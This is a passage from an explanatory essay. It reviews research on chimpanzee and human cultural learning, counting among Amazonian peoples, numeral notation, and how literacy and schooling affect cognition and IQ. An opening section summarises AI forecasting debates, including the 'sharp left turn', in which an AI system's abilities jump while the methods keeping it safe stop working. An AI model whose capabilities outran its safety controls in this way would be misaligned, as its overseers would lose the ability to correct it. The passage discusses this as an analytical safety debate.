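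The two sides disagree less about recorded history than about human origins. Yudkowsky accepts that people went from handaxes to nuclear power by adding ways of thinking that didn't require a new brain. The experiments best fit a mixed account, in which evolution changed the brain in ways that made people much better at learning from each other, and culture then produced most of the remaining difference from other apes. But because the experiments compare living species, they cannot establish whether the change in brains was small or in what order things happened.

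### Sudden jumps in AI ability

People who forecast AI progress argue about chimpanzees because the rise of humans looks like a sudden jump. Animals got gradually cleverer for about 500 million years, and then one lineage took over the world within the last seven million. Alexander calculates that if AI had progressed since 1955 at the same relative speed, the step from chimpanzee to human would have taken about a year.

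The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects a more gradual transition, in which world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in one year. He thinks the human jump was sudden because evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technology, science or accumulating culture, so simple changes could have made them much better at all three. But AI companies try to make their systems useful at every stage, so they should find such easy improvements early and usefulness should rise smoothly.

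The 2024 chimpanzee experiment gives this a little support, because the chimpanzees had an ability to learn from others that went unused while there was nobody to learn from. However, the experiment cannot show what selection favoured millions of years ago. Evidence about apes also has no bearing on the second half of Christiano's argument, which depends on how well companies find improvements.

Yudkowsky answered that evolution did not select humans for science either, and that a brain that evolved for chipping flint and outwitting rivals happened to be general enough for physics. He conceded that progress should look somewhat different when engineers aim at generality directly, but he did not think this meant progress would be smooth. Alexander ended the exchange persuaded that the chimpanzee comparison should not count for much.

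Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, goes further and says human evolution should carry no weight as evidence for that idea. In a "sharp left turn", an AI system's abilities would suddenly grow across many fields while the methods that kept it safe stop working. Pope argues that humans made such a leap in ability because animals lose nearly all of their learning when they die, and culture let humans pass some of it on.

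He estimates that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes, even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives them. A brain that updates itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while genetic evolution makes one. The one part in 10,000 is an assumption, and so is treating one brain update as worth at least as much as one generation of natural selection. No experiment with apes or children has measured either number.

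Pope argues that AI development has no comparable waste to eliminate. Developers train each new model from scratch, but each uses far more computing power than the last. If every model used ten times as much computation as the one before, keeping all the computation from earlier models would add only about 11% to the newest model's total. He still thinks AI could advance very fast in other ways, such as AI systems doing AI research or gathering their own training data, but he expects a smaller relative jump than culture gave humans.

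The animal experiments mainly complicate the historical half of Pope's argument. Chimpanzees and even bumblebees can pass on skills, so this ability did not begin with human culture. Van Leeuwen and colleagues doubt that limits on social transmission alone hold other species back. Pope's answer to this kind of objection is that animals already pass on as much as they can, so each generation gets a head start from its parents, but the head start does not grow from one generation to the next.

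Gradual improvements in copying could greatly increase what a population knows, without any single moment when culture began. In a toy model, suppose each generation works out ten skills for itself and passes on half of everything it knows. Its knowledge levels off at 20 skills. If it passes on 90%, the total levels off at 100, and at 99% it reaches 1,000.

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, objected to the half of Pope's argument about AI. Pope had said he did not expect any developer to suddenly get 100,000 to a billion times more computing power than its predecessors. Byrnes replied that a jump would not require that, because a training run could produce importantly new abilities through a better algorithm or autonomous learning. AlphaZero, for example, mastered chess and Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. Humanity as a whole also learned without a teacher,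 so an AI system that could do the same in science would resemble human culture more closely than one trained on what people have already written.

Another participant in the discussion under Pope's essay answered that autonomous learning has no special advantage unless other training data run short. On this view, the jump in Byrnes's scenario comes instead from a sudden large improvement in algorithms, and such improvements had so far been rare. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues that AI systems doing AI research would pass their discoveries on to their successors, which is much the same mechanism that Pope credits for the human leap.

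## What do number words and written numerals let people do?

Without being taught, people can see at a glance exactly how many things are in front of them, up to three or four, and can estimate larger numbers. Babies and many animals can do both, so neither ability depends on number words. Language in general may still matter. *Delayed First Language Exposure Negatively Impacts Representation of Small Quantities* reports that deaf and hard-of-hearing children who gained a first language late had difficulty even with very small sets, which psychologists had thought people could track without language.

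When people estimate a number, their errors grow in proportion to it, a pattern called Weber's law. Psychologists measure this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of people's answers divided by the size of the set. For American college students who estimate without counting, the coefficient is about 0.15, so their answers are typically off by about one for a set of eight and about three for a set of twenty. People whose errors grow this way are probably estimating, even if the experimenter asked for an exact answer.

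### People who do not count

The Mundurukú of Brazil have expressions only for the numbers one to five. *Exact and Approximate Arithmetic in an Amazonian Indigene Group* (Pica, Lemer and colleagues, 2004) compared 55 Mundurukú speakers with ten French speakers. When shown two clouds of 20 to 80 dots, even the youngest Mundurukú group, children of about five, picked the cloud with more dots 70% of the time. In another task, participants saw two sets of dots drop into a can and compared the total with a third set. Every Mundurukú group got at least 80% right, and the French speakers did no better.

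The Mundurukú had trouble with exact subtraction when the numbers were larger. Some dots went into the can, some came out, and participants pointed to a picture of what was left, which was always none, one or two. The Mundurukú were almost always right if the can started with fewer than four dots. If it started with eight, they were right half the time, compared with a third for guessing. The French participants found the larger numbers only slightly harder.

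Number words alone did not make the Mundurukú exact about quantities. They also used their word for five, which means "one hand", for six, seven, eight or nine dots, and when shown five dots they used it in only 28% of answers. Pica and colleagues suggest that exactness also depends on a counting routine, in which a person recites the words in a fixed order and pairs each with one object. Five studies of American children aged three to five support this. Children's ability to match sets exactly depended on whether they understood how counting works, not simply on whether they knew a few number words, although some who understood counting still failed to match the sets.

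The Pirahã do not even have a word for exactly one. When Frank and colleagues started with ten spools of thread and removed them one at a time, speakers used *hói*, which linguists had once translated as "one", for as many as six.

Gordon (2004), in *Numerical Cognition Without Words*, had argued from earlier experiments that people without number words cannot represent exact quantities even as small as four or five. He tested seven Pirahã adults, four of whom supplied most of the data, by asking them to lay out as many batteries as he did. With two rows side by side, they were right about three quarters of the time for the largest sets. In harder versions, such as matching a row that pointed away from them, accuracy on larger sets fell to zero. Their average answers were still close to correct, with a coefficient of variation of about 0.15, so they estimated as well as other people do.

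Frank and colleagues challenged this because their own participants scored almost perfectly on side-by-side rows. They suspected that Gordon's batteries had rolled about on an uneven surface. MIT's *The relationship between culture and cognition / language* adds that Gordon's participants may have misunderstood the task, since in one video someone says "he wants you to do it faster".

A retest in another village did not reproduce the near-perfect score. Caleb Everett's *Linguistic Relativity and Numeric Cognition* (2013) reports that fourteen adults, tested with the same kind of spools and balloons, got only 32 of 56 right with the rows side by side. On the two harder tasks, a hidden row and a row pointing away, they scored exactly the same as the people in the earlier study. Everett attributes the difference to Keren Madora, a linguist who had been teaching people in the first village to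 count with number words she had invented. He says Frank and colleagues did not know this.

If the villagers had remembered those words, however, they should also have done better with the hidden row and used the words when asked how many spools there were, but they did neither. Madora's lessons included matching exercises, so practice at lining things up may explain the difference better than new words do. Either way, we can be less certain than the first study suggested that people match large sets exactly without any teaching.

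### Does counting create the idea of an exact number?

The Pirahã also lack money, schools and most other reasons to care about exact numbers, and any of these gaps could explain their results. In *Number without a language model* (2011), Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues therefore studied four Nicaraguan homesigners, deaf adults who communicate only through their own gestures. They had jobs and earned money, and most could judge whether nine 10-unit coins were worth more than a 100-unit note.

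The homesigners held up fingers to show how many things they had seen, but for larger numbers they were often slightly wrong. One showed nine fingers for ten sheep. On matching tasks with sets above three, they were right 33% of the time, while hearing Nicaraguans who had never been to school scored 91% and deaf users of American Sign Language 94%. So neither a lack of schooling nor deafness explains the errors, which the homesigners made even though they lived among people who count.

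A further test separated the idea of an exact number from the ability to work one out. The experimenter put some objects in a box and held up the same number of fingers. She then stirred the objects, left them alone, removed one, or doubled them. The homesigners repeated her gesture 97% of the time when the number had not changed, and never when it had. They understood that taking one object away leaves a different number, but often could not tell which number it was. This is strong evidence against the view that people need number words to have any idea of exact quantity, although the homesigners may have picked up the idea from the people around them.

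Comparisons within one society avoid some of these difficulties. Pitt, Gibson and Piantadosi (2022), in *Exact Number Concepts Are Limited to the Verbal Count Range*, tested thirty adults among the Tsimane', a farming and foraging people in Bolivia. MIT News' *Study suggests words are needed to think about numbers* gives the details. Half could count to between six and twenty, and the other half to at least forty. They had to match a horizontal line of objects with a vertical one, so they could not pair the objects off. Someone who could count to ten began to make mistakes at eight or nine, and someone who could count to fifteen began to make them at thirteen or fourteen.

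More schooling could make people better at both counting and matching, but it would not obviously make each person's errors begin just below the highest number that person can count to. Pitt and colleagues conclude that counting makes large exact numbers possible, not just easier to handle. The evidence would be stronger if teaching people to count further moved the point at which their errors began.

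Gibson himself says the system need not consist of words, and that fingers or something similar would also work. The Aboriginal Australian children in the first section, who used the layout of objects, seem to be an example. Frank and colleagues call number words a tool for remembering quantities, while Pitt and colleagues say the words make exact concepts possible. But both groups expect a person with no exact way of keeping track to fail when there are more than a few objects and no way to pair them off. They still disagree largely about whether someone who can't hold "exactly eight" in mind lacks the concept of eight or only a means of remembering it.

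People can base such a system on their hands and feet. da Silva Sinha, Sabino and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language*, found that Awetý, another language of Brazil, has exactly twenty number expressions built this way. The expression for six describes crossing over to the other hand, and the one for twenty means "our feet are complete". Twelve Awetý speakers reproduced lines of up to twenty blocks with about 97% accuracy, against 98–99% for twelve Portuguese speakers. The Awetý speakers were also right 87.5% of the time when they had to lay out one block for each knock in a recording. An earlier description had reported only five or ten number words in the language, so some claims that a people cannot count may rest on inadequate fieldwork. The experiment did not test quantities above twenty, so it cannot show whether Awetý speakers can also be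 exact about larger ones.

### What a written numeral adds

Written numbers, unlike spoken ones, stay available and can be rearranged. How much this helps depends on the notation. Zhang and Norman (1995), in *A Representational Analysis of Numeration Systems*, distinguish what a reader can see on the page from what the reader has to know already. In a tally of twelve strokes, the whole quantity is visible. In "12", the reader can see the order of the digits but has to remember what each digit means and that the left-hand place is for tens.

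Their analysis has four levels. The first is the number of dimensions. A tally has one, the number of strokes, whereas "300" has two, an amount (three) and a size of unit (hundreds). The second level is how the notation shows each dimension. Arabic numerals show the amount by the shape of the digit and the unit by its position. Egyptian hieroglyphic numerals showed the amount by repeating a sign and the unit by the sign's shape. The third level is the base, usually ten, and the fourth is the particular symbols. Binary works like our own system but has base two, so it needs only two symbols but has longer numerals, such as 1100 for twelve.

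The notation people use determines how much of a calculation they have to do from memory, whether marks on paper are part of the thinking or only an aid to it (a question for a later section).

### Thirty-six times twelve

Multiplying with Roman numerals is fairly easy, as 36 × 12 shows, although many popular histories describe it as nearly impossible.

To multiply 36 by 12 in Arabic numerals, a schoolchild multiplies 6 and then 3 by 2, which gives the row 72, and then both by 1, which gives the row 360. Adding the rows gives 432. This takes four single-digit multiplications and a few small additions.

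In Roman numerals the problem is XXXVI × XII. It is simplest to write four as IIII and not IV, as in the table of numeral systems that De Cruz, Neth and Schlimm give in *The cognitive basis of arithmetic*. The method is to multiply every symbol in one number by every symbol in the other:

1. Multiplying XXXVI by X gives CCCLX.
2. Multiplying it by each I gives another XXXVI, so there are two of these.
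3. Putting all the symbols together in order of size gives CCC L XXXXXXX VV II.
4. Two Vs make an X, five Xs make an L, and two Ls make a C. The answer is CCCCXXXII, or 432.

This takes fifteen products, but ten of them are only copying because they multiply by one. There is also much less to memorise. The table counts each pair of numbers once, regardless of order, and leaves out sums with zero and products with zero or one.

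| | Arabic numerals | Roman numerals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Products needed for 36 × 12 | 4 | 15 |
| Products needed for 2,347 × 5,168 | 16 | 144 |
| Multiplication facts to memorise | 36 | 9, for answers below 5,000 |
| Addition facts or exchange rules to memorise | 45 | 6 |

Dirk Schlimm and Hansjörg Neth reached a similar conclusion in *Modeling Ancient and Modern Arithmetic Practices* (2008), in which they simulated addition and multiplication step by step with Roman and Arabic numerals. Calculating with Roman numerals relied less on memory but took more steps on paper, because the numbers contain more symbols. For addition, Roman numerals work about as well as Arabic ones and are arguably easier to learn. To add XXVII and XV, one combines the symbols and replaces VV with X to get XXXXII.

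The advantage of Arabic numerals grows with the size of the numbers. They also need no new symbols for millions or billions, only more places. But ease of calculation may not be why Europeans switched from Roman numerals. The Romans did much of their arithmetic with counters on a board and used numerals mainly to record the results. *Learning and understanding numeral systems* notes that the reasons for the change, which took place between about 1200 and 1500, remain largely unknown.

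### An abacus in the head

With enough practice, some abacus users no longer need the physical tool. A Japanese-style abacus has a rod for each decimal place, with one bead worth five and four beads worth one each. These users move imaginary beads instead, often twitching their fingers as they calculate. Experts can add long columns of numbers in seconds this way.

Michael Frank, who had also tested the Pirahã, and David Barner studied children in India who had learned this technique. In *Representing Exact Number Visually Using Mental Abacus* (2012), they conclude that the children stored the imaginary abacus as a row of separate columns and could hold only about three or four columns at once. That is close to the number of objects people can usually keep in mind by sight. So the technique appears to use an ordinary visual ability, with each column representing a whole digit but counting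 as only one object.

They also had people do sums while doing another task that used language. This greatly disrupted people without abacus training but had relatively little effect on the trained children. People can therefore do exact arithmetic without relying on number words, at least once they have learned a different system. But the children all knew how to count, so this does not show that anyone could learn the abacus without number words.

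Expert users might have been unusually gifted to begin with. *Learning Mathematics in a Visuospatial Format* (Barner and colleagues, 2016) reports a randomised trial that tested this possibility with 204 Indian schoolchildren, aged five to seven at the start. Over three years, one group learned mental abacus and the other had extra lessons in ordinary mathematics. The abacus group became better at arithmetic, but the training did not improve basic abilities such as working memory. Children who started with better spatial working memory got more out of the lessons.

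Mental abacus meets only one of the first section's two tests for an upgrade to the mind. People can carry it with them, but it helps with few kinds of task. The children gained a powerful way of doing sums, but no general increase in mental power.

### Notation and later discoveries

A notation improves people's ability to make further advances only if those who use it go on to discover more, or sooner. It is easy to document that a notation saves work, but much harder to show that it made a discovery happen sooner, because nobody can rerun history without the notation.

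Logarithm tables are the best example of how written numerals save work. John Napier published the first tables in 1614, and Henry Briggs soon developed the more convenient base-ten version. The base-ten logarithm of a number is the power to which ten must be raised to produce it, and adding the logarithms of two numbers gives the logarithm of their product. To multiply 2,347 by 5,168, one looks up 3.37051 and 3.71332, adds them to get 7.08383, and finds the number with that logarithm, which is about 12,129,000. This takes three look-ups and one addition instead of the sixteen single-digit multiplications in long multiplication, though the result is less precise.

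Astronomers had to do thousands of such calculations. Johannes Kepler built logarithms into his *Rudolphine Tables* of 1627, which people used to predict the positions of the planets. The astronomer Pierre-Simon Laplace reportedly said that logarithms had doubled astronomers' lives by shortening their labours. That is an exaggeration, but logarithms did save time for people who were making discoveries.

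Some writers go further and suggest that logarithms led Kepler to his third law, under which the square of a planet's orbital period is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the sun. This relationship is a straight line when plotted on logarithmic scales. Kepler found the law in 1618, about a year after he seems to have first seen Napier's book. The suggestion is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly this timing.

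Algebraic notation helped people generalise. In the ninth century, al-Khwarizmi wrote out his problems in words, such as "a square and ten roots equal thirty-nine", which is now written *x*² + 10*x* = 39. In 1591 François Viète began to use letters for known quantities as well as unknown ones, so that a single formula could cover every equation of the same form. However, symbols were not necessary for solving cubic equations. Girolamo Cardano had published the solution in 1545, mostly in words, although he had to deal with thirteen types of cubic separately, partly because he avoided negative coefficients.

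Letters between mathematicians provide more direct evidence that notation can prompt new ideas. Isaac Newton explained to Gottfried Leibniz in 1676 that since others wrote *a*² and *a*³ for repeated multiplication, he wrote *a*^½ for a square root. He was extending a pattern in the symbols to a case that repeated multiplication cannot explain, because multiplying *a* by itself half a time makes no sense. In 1695 Leibniz and Guillaume de l'Hôpital discussed a similar puzzle. Leibniz wrote *d*ⁿ for taking a rate of change *n* times, and they considered what this would mean if *n* were one half. The notation had led them to a question that mathematicians had no proper theory to answer until the nineteenth century.

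Leibniz's notation for calculus also makes some rules easy to remember. If *y* depends on *u*, and *u* depends on *x*, then d*y*/d*x* = d*y*/d*u* × d*u*/d*x*, as though the two d*u*s cancelled like numbers in a fraction. Newton's notation, which put dots over letters, doesn't show this pattern. Keeping Newton's dots may have slowed British mathematicians down in the eighteenth century, as a popular story holds, but nobody has managed to separate the effect of the dots from that of isolation. The quarrel over who had invented calculus had also cut the British off from their colleagues on the Continent. Colin Maclaurin, moreover, did important work within the Newtonian tradition. Charles Babbage and his friends at Cambridge believed something like the popular story, and campaigned for Leibniz's symbols from 1812.

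## What do reading and schooling do to the mind and the brain?

Numerals and algebra help people with particular kinds of problems. From the 1960s, several scholars claimed that writing as a whole had done much more, by making abstract and logical thought possible.

In an influential 1963 paper, *The Consequences of Literacy*, the anthropologist Jack Goody and the literary historian Ian Watt argued that people in societies without writing gradually change their stories about the past to suit the present, and no one can check. Once there are texts, a reader can compare two accounts and see that they conflict. Goody and Watt thought that history, scepticism and formal logic grew out of such comparisons in ancient Greece, where the alphabet was easy enough for many people to learn. Walter Ong, a Jesuit priest and literary scholar, went further in *Orality and Literacy* (1982), arguing that writing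 restructures consciousness, so that literate people think differently even when they are only talking.

Goody and Watt's argument is mainly about societies, and it could be true even if readers gained nothing except better records. Ong's claim is about individual minds, so psychologists can test it by comparing people who read with people who do not.

In 1931 and 1932 the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria interviewed villagers in Uzbekistan, where the government was setting up collective farms and literacy classes. He showed them pictures of a hammer, a saw, a log and a hatchet and asked which did not belong. People who had been to school removed the log, because the others are tools. One illiterate peasant wanted to keep all four, since a saw and a hatchet are no use without wood. Of 26 illiterate villagers, 21 grouped things only by how people use them together, while all 12 young people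 with a year or two of schooling grouped them by category.

Luria also told people that all bears in the far north are white and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north, and asked what colour the bears are there. Some villagers replied that they had never been there and that he should ask someone who had. Declining to rely on a stranger's claims is sensible, and it does not show that they were unable to reason. Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *The cultural construction of "executive function"*, note that unschooled people do much better on such puzzles when the experimenter sets them in an imaginary world.

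### Readers who had never been to school

A more basic flaw was that Luria's comparison could not separate the effects of reading from those of schooling. The young people who could read had learned at school, where they had also practised answering odd questions from a stranger who already knew the answer. Later research had the same problem. In the 1960s Patricia Greenfield asked Wolof children in Senegal to sort pictures and objects. Those who went to school switched more readily from sorting by colour to sorting by shape or use, and explained their choices better, than those who did not. She and Jerome Bruner concluded that written language promotes mental growth, but the difference could have come from other parts of schooling.

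*Literacy without Schooling* (Scribner and Cole, 1978) describes research that separated the effects of reading from those of schooling among the Vai of Liberia. The Vai invented their own script in the 19th century, with a character for each syllable. Between 20 and 25% of Vai men could read and write it. They had learned it from other Vai, without schools or professional teachers, and without having to master a body of book knowledge. Spinuzzi (2018), in *Reading :: The Psychology of Literacy*, says that Scribner and Cole designed the research with Luria's expedition in mind.

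They gave questionnaires and tests to more than 700 adults, including sorting and reasoning tasks like those behind the earlier claims. People with more years of schooling did better. But men who could read only the Vai script did no better on any of these tests than people who could not read.

Scribner and Cole next tested a more modest idea, that reading makes people better at analysing language. They asked people to explain what was wrong with an ungrammatical sentence, to define words, and to say whether the name of a thing is separate from the thing itself. Vai readers did slightly better on some tasks, such as explaining grammatical mistakes. But people who did well on one task were hardly more likely to do well on another, so the tasks did not seem to depend on a single ability to think about language.

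After a year of this, they watched how people used the script and designed tests to match. The most common use was writing letters, and a literate man might send and receive from one to forty a month. A letter has to make sense to someone who is not there, and the Vai customarily open one with a sentence telling the reader what it is about. Scribner and Cole therefore taught people a board game in which two players race counters across coloured stripes, and asked them to explain it to somebody who had never seen it. Vai readers explained the game much more fully than non-readers, both face to face and in a dictated letter, and almost always began by saying what kind of game it was.

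The second test was based on how people read the Vai script, which has no spaces between words and does not mark tone, even though tone distinguishes many Vai words. Readers therefore say strings of syllables aloud in different ways until they hear something that makes sense. Scribner and Cole played recordings of sentences that a speaker had broken up into separate syllables. Advanced readers of the script understood and repeated these sentences better than anyone else, but they had no advantage when the speaker paused only between words.

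The 1981 book on the project, *The Psychology of Literacy*, reports an equally narrow effect of reading Arabic. Many Vai had learned to recite the Qur'an by adding a little at a time. They were good at remembering a list that grew by one word on each trial, but had no better memory in general.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that learning to read is enough to make someone a more abstract or logical thinker. They are weaker evidence about reading in a society full of books, because the Vai used their script for few purposes. Scribner and Cole accepted this, and expected that people who used writing for more purposes would gain more skills, until the result might be hard to distinguish from a general improvement in thinking.

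The Vai results also do little to weaken Goody and Watt's claim about societies. Goody, Scribner and Cole studied a Vai Muslim association that had a written constitution and by-laws. Writing can change how such an association runs its affairs even if its members reason as they did before.

### Hearing the sounds in a word

Some effects of reading are large as well as specific. In 1979 José Morais and colleagues published an experiment with sixty adults from a poor rural area of Portugal. Thirty could not read, and thirty had learned in adult classes. The experimenters asked them to add a sound to the start of a made-up word or take one away, for example by turning "purso" into "urso". Those who could read succeeded about 72% of the time, and those who could not, about 19%.

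People can speak a language without knowing that its words consist of separate consonants and vowels, but they need this knowledge to use an alphabet, because each letter stands for roughly one such sound. Most readers find the task so easy that they wrongly assume any speaker can do it. In 1986 Charles Read and colleagues found that Chinese adults who read only the traditional characters did about as badly as the Portuguese non-readers, while those who had also learned to write Chinese in an alphabet did well. So the skill comes from learning an alphabet rather than from literacy in general.

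### What changes in the brain

Reading is a standard example of what Heyes calls a cognitive gadget, and brain scans show where in the brain it develops. Dehaene, Pegado and colleagues (2010), in *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language*, scanned 63 adults in Portugal and Brazil. Ten could not read, 22 had missed school as children but learned to read as adults, and 31 had learned at school. Eleven of those 31 came from the same social background as the non-readers. Comparing the non-readers with those who learned as adults made it possible to separate the effects of literacy from those of schooling, since both groups had missed school.

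The participants looked at faces, houses, tools, checkerboards and strings of letters, and listened to speech, while the scanner measured changes in blood oxygen, which indicate how active each part of the brain is. The experimenters then looked for regions where the response varied with how many words a person could read per minute.

The biggest difference was in the visual word form area, a patch on the underside of the brain, towards the back on the left. It responded much more strongly to letters in better readers. In each person's most word-sensitive spot, reading speed accounted for nearly half of the variation between people in the strength of the response. In readers, written sentences also activated most of the areas that process speech.

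Literacy affected hearing and basic vision too. The response to spoken sentences roughly doubled in the planum temporale, an area that processes speech sounds. This may help explain the results of the 1979 Portuguese experiment. The part of the brain where visual processing starts responded more to horizontal checkerboards but not to vertical ones, presumably because lines of text run across the page. Nearly all of these changes also appeared in people who had learned to read as adults.

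Comparing readers with non-readers cannot rule out the effects of other differences between them. In the same study, some brain areas responded more strongly to faces and houses in better readers, but this turned out to depend on whether people lived in a town or the countryside. Scanning people before and after teaching them to read gives more convincing evidence. Skeide, Kumar and colleagues (2017) did this in India in *Learning to read alters cortico-subcortical cross-talk in the visual system of illiterates*. Nautilus' *Learning to read in your 30s profoundly transforms the brain* reports that nearly all the participants were women in their thirties, most of whom could not read any Hindi at the start. As they learned, activity in visual areas of the outer brain became more closely aligned with activity in structures deep inside the brain.

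These changes are impressive, but they don't show that readers are more capable in general, because any lasting skill, including juggling, must alter the brain somehow.

### Does reading take space from faces?

Writing is too recent for the brain to have evolved an area for it, so the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene explains the visual word form area by "neuronal recycling". A child starts with a visual system that already recognises objects and faces. *Let's face it* (Ventura, 2014) lists the reasons why one part of this system is especially suitable for print. This part favours whatever is at the centre of gaze, where people see fine detail, recognises a shape despite changes in size or position, and has fairly direct connections to the language areas. With practice, cells there become tuned to letters and their combinations, which is why readers of every script use almost the same spot.

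Learning to read sometimes means overcoming an older habit of the visual system. The brain normally treats mirror images as the same thing, since a cup is still a cup when its handle points the other way, but a reader has to tell *b* from *d*. *The impact of learning to read on visual processing* suggests that reading may change only those visual habits that conflict with it. The paper describes a large study of children that found no effect of learning to read on general tests of visual skill.

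The recycling hypothesis also suggests that reading might take over cortex that would otherwise respond to faces or objects. *Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex* calls this competition the core tenet of the hypothesis as it applies to literacy. Dehaene and colleagues found some evidence for it. The visual word form area responded more strongly to faces in people who could not read than in readers from the same background. But across all 63 people, the link between this response and reading speed was too weak to be statistically reliable. The areas that responded most to faces were unaffected, while the zone around them responded less. This reduction was clearest in people who had learned to read as children.

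A larger study, *Learning to read recycles visual cortical networks without destruction* (Hervais-Adelman, Kumar and colleagues, 2019), did not find the loss. It compared more than ninety adults with very different levels of literacy from a remote part of northern India (Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, *Learning to read boosts the visual brain*, 2019). The areas that responded to faces, houses and tools were no smaller in readers and had not moved. Responses to letters and faces had become more alike, as if reading had been added to the older function without replacing it.

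The evidence from children is mixed. *The emergence of the visual word form* followed children as they learned to read and found that their brain areas for faces and objects were largely in place by the age of five or six and changed very little over almost two years. However, *Literacy acquisition facilitates inversion effects for faces* cites a study in which the visual word form area responded less to faces as young children learned more letters. Learning to read may slightly limit how far the face areas spread in childhood, but the claim that it takes over areas already in use now looks weak.

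A weaker response in one patch of brain would matter most if readers were worse at recognising faces, but the scans do not show that they are. Behavioural comparisons suggest that readers are, if anything, better at it. People find upside-down faces harder to recognise than upright ones, and a larger gap is usually a sign of skill with upright faces. The study of inversion effects found a larger gap in literate adults than in illiterate ones.

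### How much does schooling raise test scores?

Among the Vai, schooling improved scores on tests where knowing the local script made no difference. The effect of schooling is hard to measure because people who do well on intelligence tests also tend to stay in school longer. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) is a meta-analysis of 42 datasets covering more than 600,000 people. In it, an extra year of education raised scores by about one to five IQ points, depending on the method. The average IQ is 100 by definition, and about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115.

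| Method | People compared | Gain per extra year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier test scores | People with the same score in youth who then had more or less education | 1.2 points |
| Changes in the law | People who had to stay at school longer and people who did not | 2.1 points |
| School entry dates | Children of similar age whose birthdays put them in different school years | 5.2 points |

The largest figure comes from schoolchildren aged about ten, and Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob found no study that followed such gains into adulthood. Many of the children's tests covered school subjects such as arithmetic, and the gain was 6.2 points on those tests and 3.8 on the others.

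Even the smallest figure may be too high, because a test taken in youth measures ability imperfectly. People who go on to university are probably a little more able than their early scores suggest, and part of that difference then looks like an effect of education. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* reports that the estimated benefit of higher education shrinks once researchers allow for this measurement error.

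Changes in the law avoid the problem because the government decides who stays in school. In *Schooling in adolescence raises IQ scores* (2012), Christian Brinch and Taryn Ann Galloway studied a Norwegian reform that raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine. Municipalities introduced it at different times between 1955 and 1972, so in a given year some teenagers had to stay in school while others of the same age elsewhere did not. Nearly all Norwegian men took an ability test for the army at about 19, and Brinch and Galloway had results for 107,223 men born between 1950 and 1958.

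The reform raised the average IQ score by 0.6 points. It added only 0.16 years to average schooling, since most boys already stayed on voluntarily or had some further training. Dividing 0.6 by 0.16 gives about 3.7 points per extra year. Setting the reform date two years earlier or later in the analysis made the effect disappear, which suggests that the gain did not just reflect some other trend. The calculation assumes that the reform worked only by keeping boys at school for longer. But the reform also gave every municipality the same academic curriculum, and better lessons may account for part of the gain.

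### General ability or particular skills?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists summarise with a general factor, or *g*. If schooling raised *g*, it should improve scores on all kinds of mental tests, especially those most closely related to *g*. If it instead taught particular skills, some scores could rise without the others.

In *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015) compared these possibilities in 1,091 Scots. All were tested at about seventy, and most had also taken an intelligence test at eleven. The researchers fitted three statistical models to ten tests from later life. In the first, education affected scores only through *g*. In the second, it also affected some individual tests directly. The third, in which education affected only individual tests, fitted best.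 More education was associated with better scores on seven tests, most clearly on remembering a story, but not on three tests of short-term memory, such as repeating numbers backwards.

This is the best direct evidence that schooling improves particular skills, though it comes from one group of people whose education was not assigned at random. They were also tested some fifty years later, so a general gain might have faded by then.

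Other studies distinguish fluid tests, which involve reasoning about unfamiliar material, from crystallised tests, which involve knowledge such as vocabulary. *The Effect of Schooling on Cognitive Skills* used the near-random dates on which young men took a military test. Ten extra days at school raised crystallised scores by about 1% of a standard deviation but did not raise fluid scores. Over a 180-day school year, the crystallised gain would be nearly three IQ points. *Schooling substantially improves intelligence* (Judd, Sauce and Klingberg, 2022) found that schooling raised both kinds of score, as well as working memory, in 6,567 children aged nine to eleven. Age may explain the difference, since teenagers finishing school have already had years of practice at the reasoning that fluid tests require.

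### The Flynn effect

Average IQ scores rose through most of the 20th century, a trend known as the Flynn effect after James Flynn, the political scientist who documented it in many countries. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* puts the worldwide gain between 1909 and 2013 at about 30 points, with 35 on tests of fluid intelligence and 25 on tests of crystallised intelligence.

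Taken literally, this means that an average person in 1909 would score about 70 today, low enough to suggest an intellectual disability. Nobody believes that half the population was disabled then. Flynn concluded that people had changed how they approach problems, and he used Luria's interviews to explain the change. Asked what dogs and rabbits have in common, someone in 1900 might have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits. A person today says that both are mammals, which earns the marks.

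Schooling certainly contributed to the rise in IQ scores. Brinch and Galloway estimate that scores in Norway rose by 1.6 points across the nine birth years they studied, and that the school reform accounts for more than a third of this rise. The share may be somewhat lower nationally, because about a quarter of the men lived in places that introduced the reform too early or too late to affect the trend. Better nutrition and medical care are other common explanations.

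The pattern of gains looks more like a change in particular skills than a rise in *g*. In 2004 Jelte Wicherts and colleagues examined five sets of test results and found that the rise in scores did not come simply from the abilities the tests have in common. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* describes gains in abstract reasoning alongside losses in routine calculation and visual-spatial skills. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* reports that scores in Austria rose between 2005 and 2018 while the correlations between tests weakened, as one would expect if people were becoming more specialised.

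Yet the biggest gains have been on tests of fluid reasoning, which schools do not teach directly, so the gains probably don't come only from learning more facts. Schools may have spread a habit of looking for abstract rules, which helps with any puzzle based on such rules. Jobs, games and machines may have spread this habit too.

In some countries the rise has stopped or reversed. Researchers have reported falling scores in Norway and Denmark, and the German study found a decline in fluid scores among students between 2012 and 2022. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg showed in 2018 that both the rise and the fall in Norway appear in comparisons of brothers born in different years. The cause must therefore be something in the environment, not changes in which families have more children. It is unclear how widespread the reversal is. *To g or Not to g?* notes that some researchers accept a slowdown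 but suspect that the apparent declines come from problems with the methods.

### Tests of self-control that depend on school

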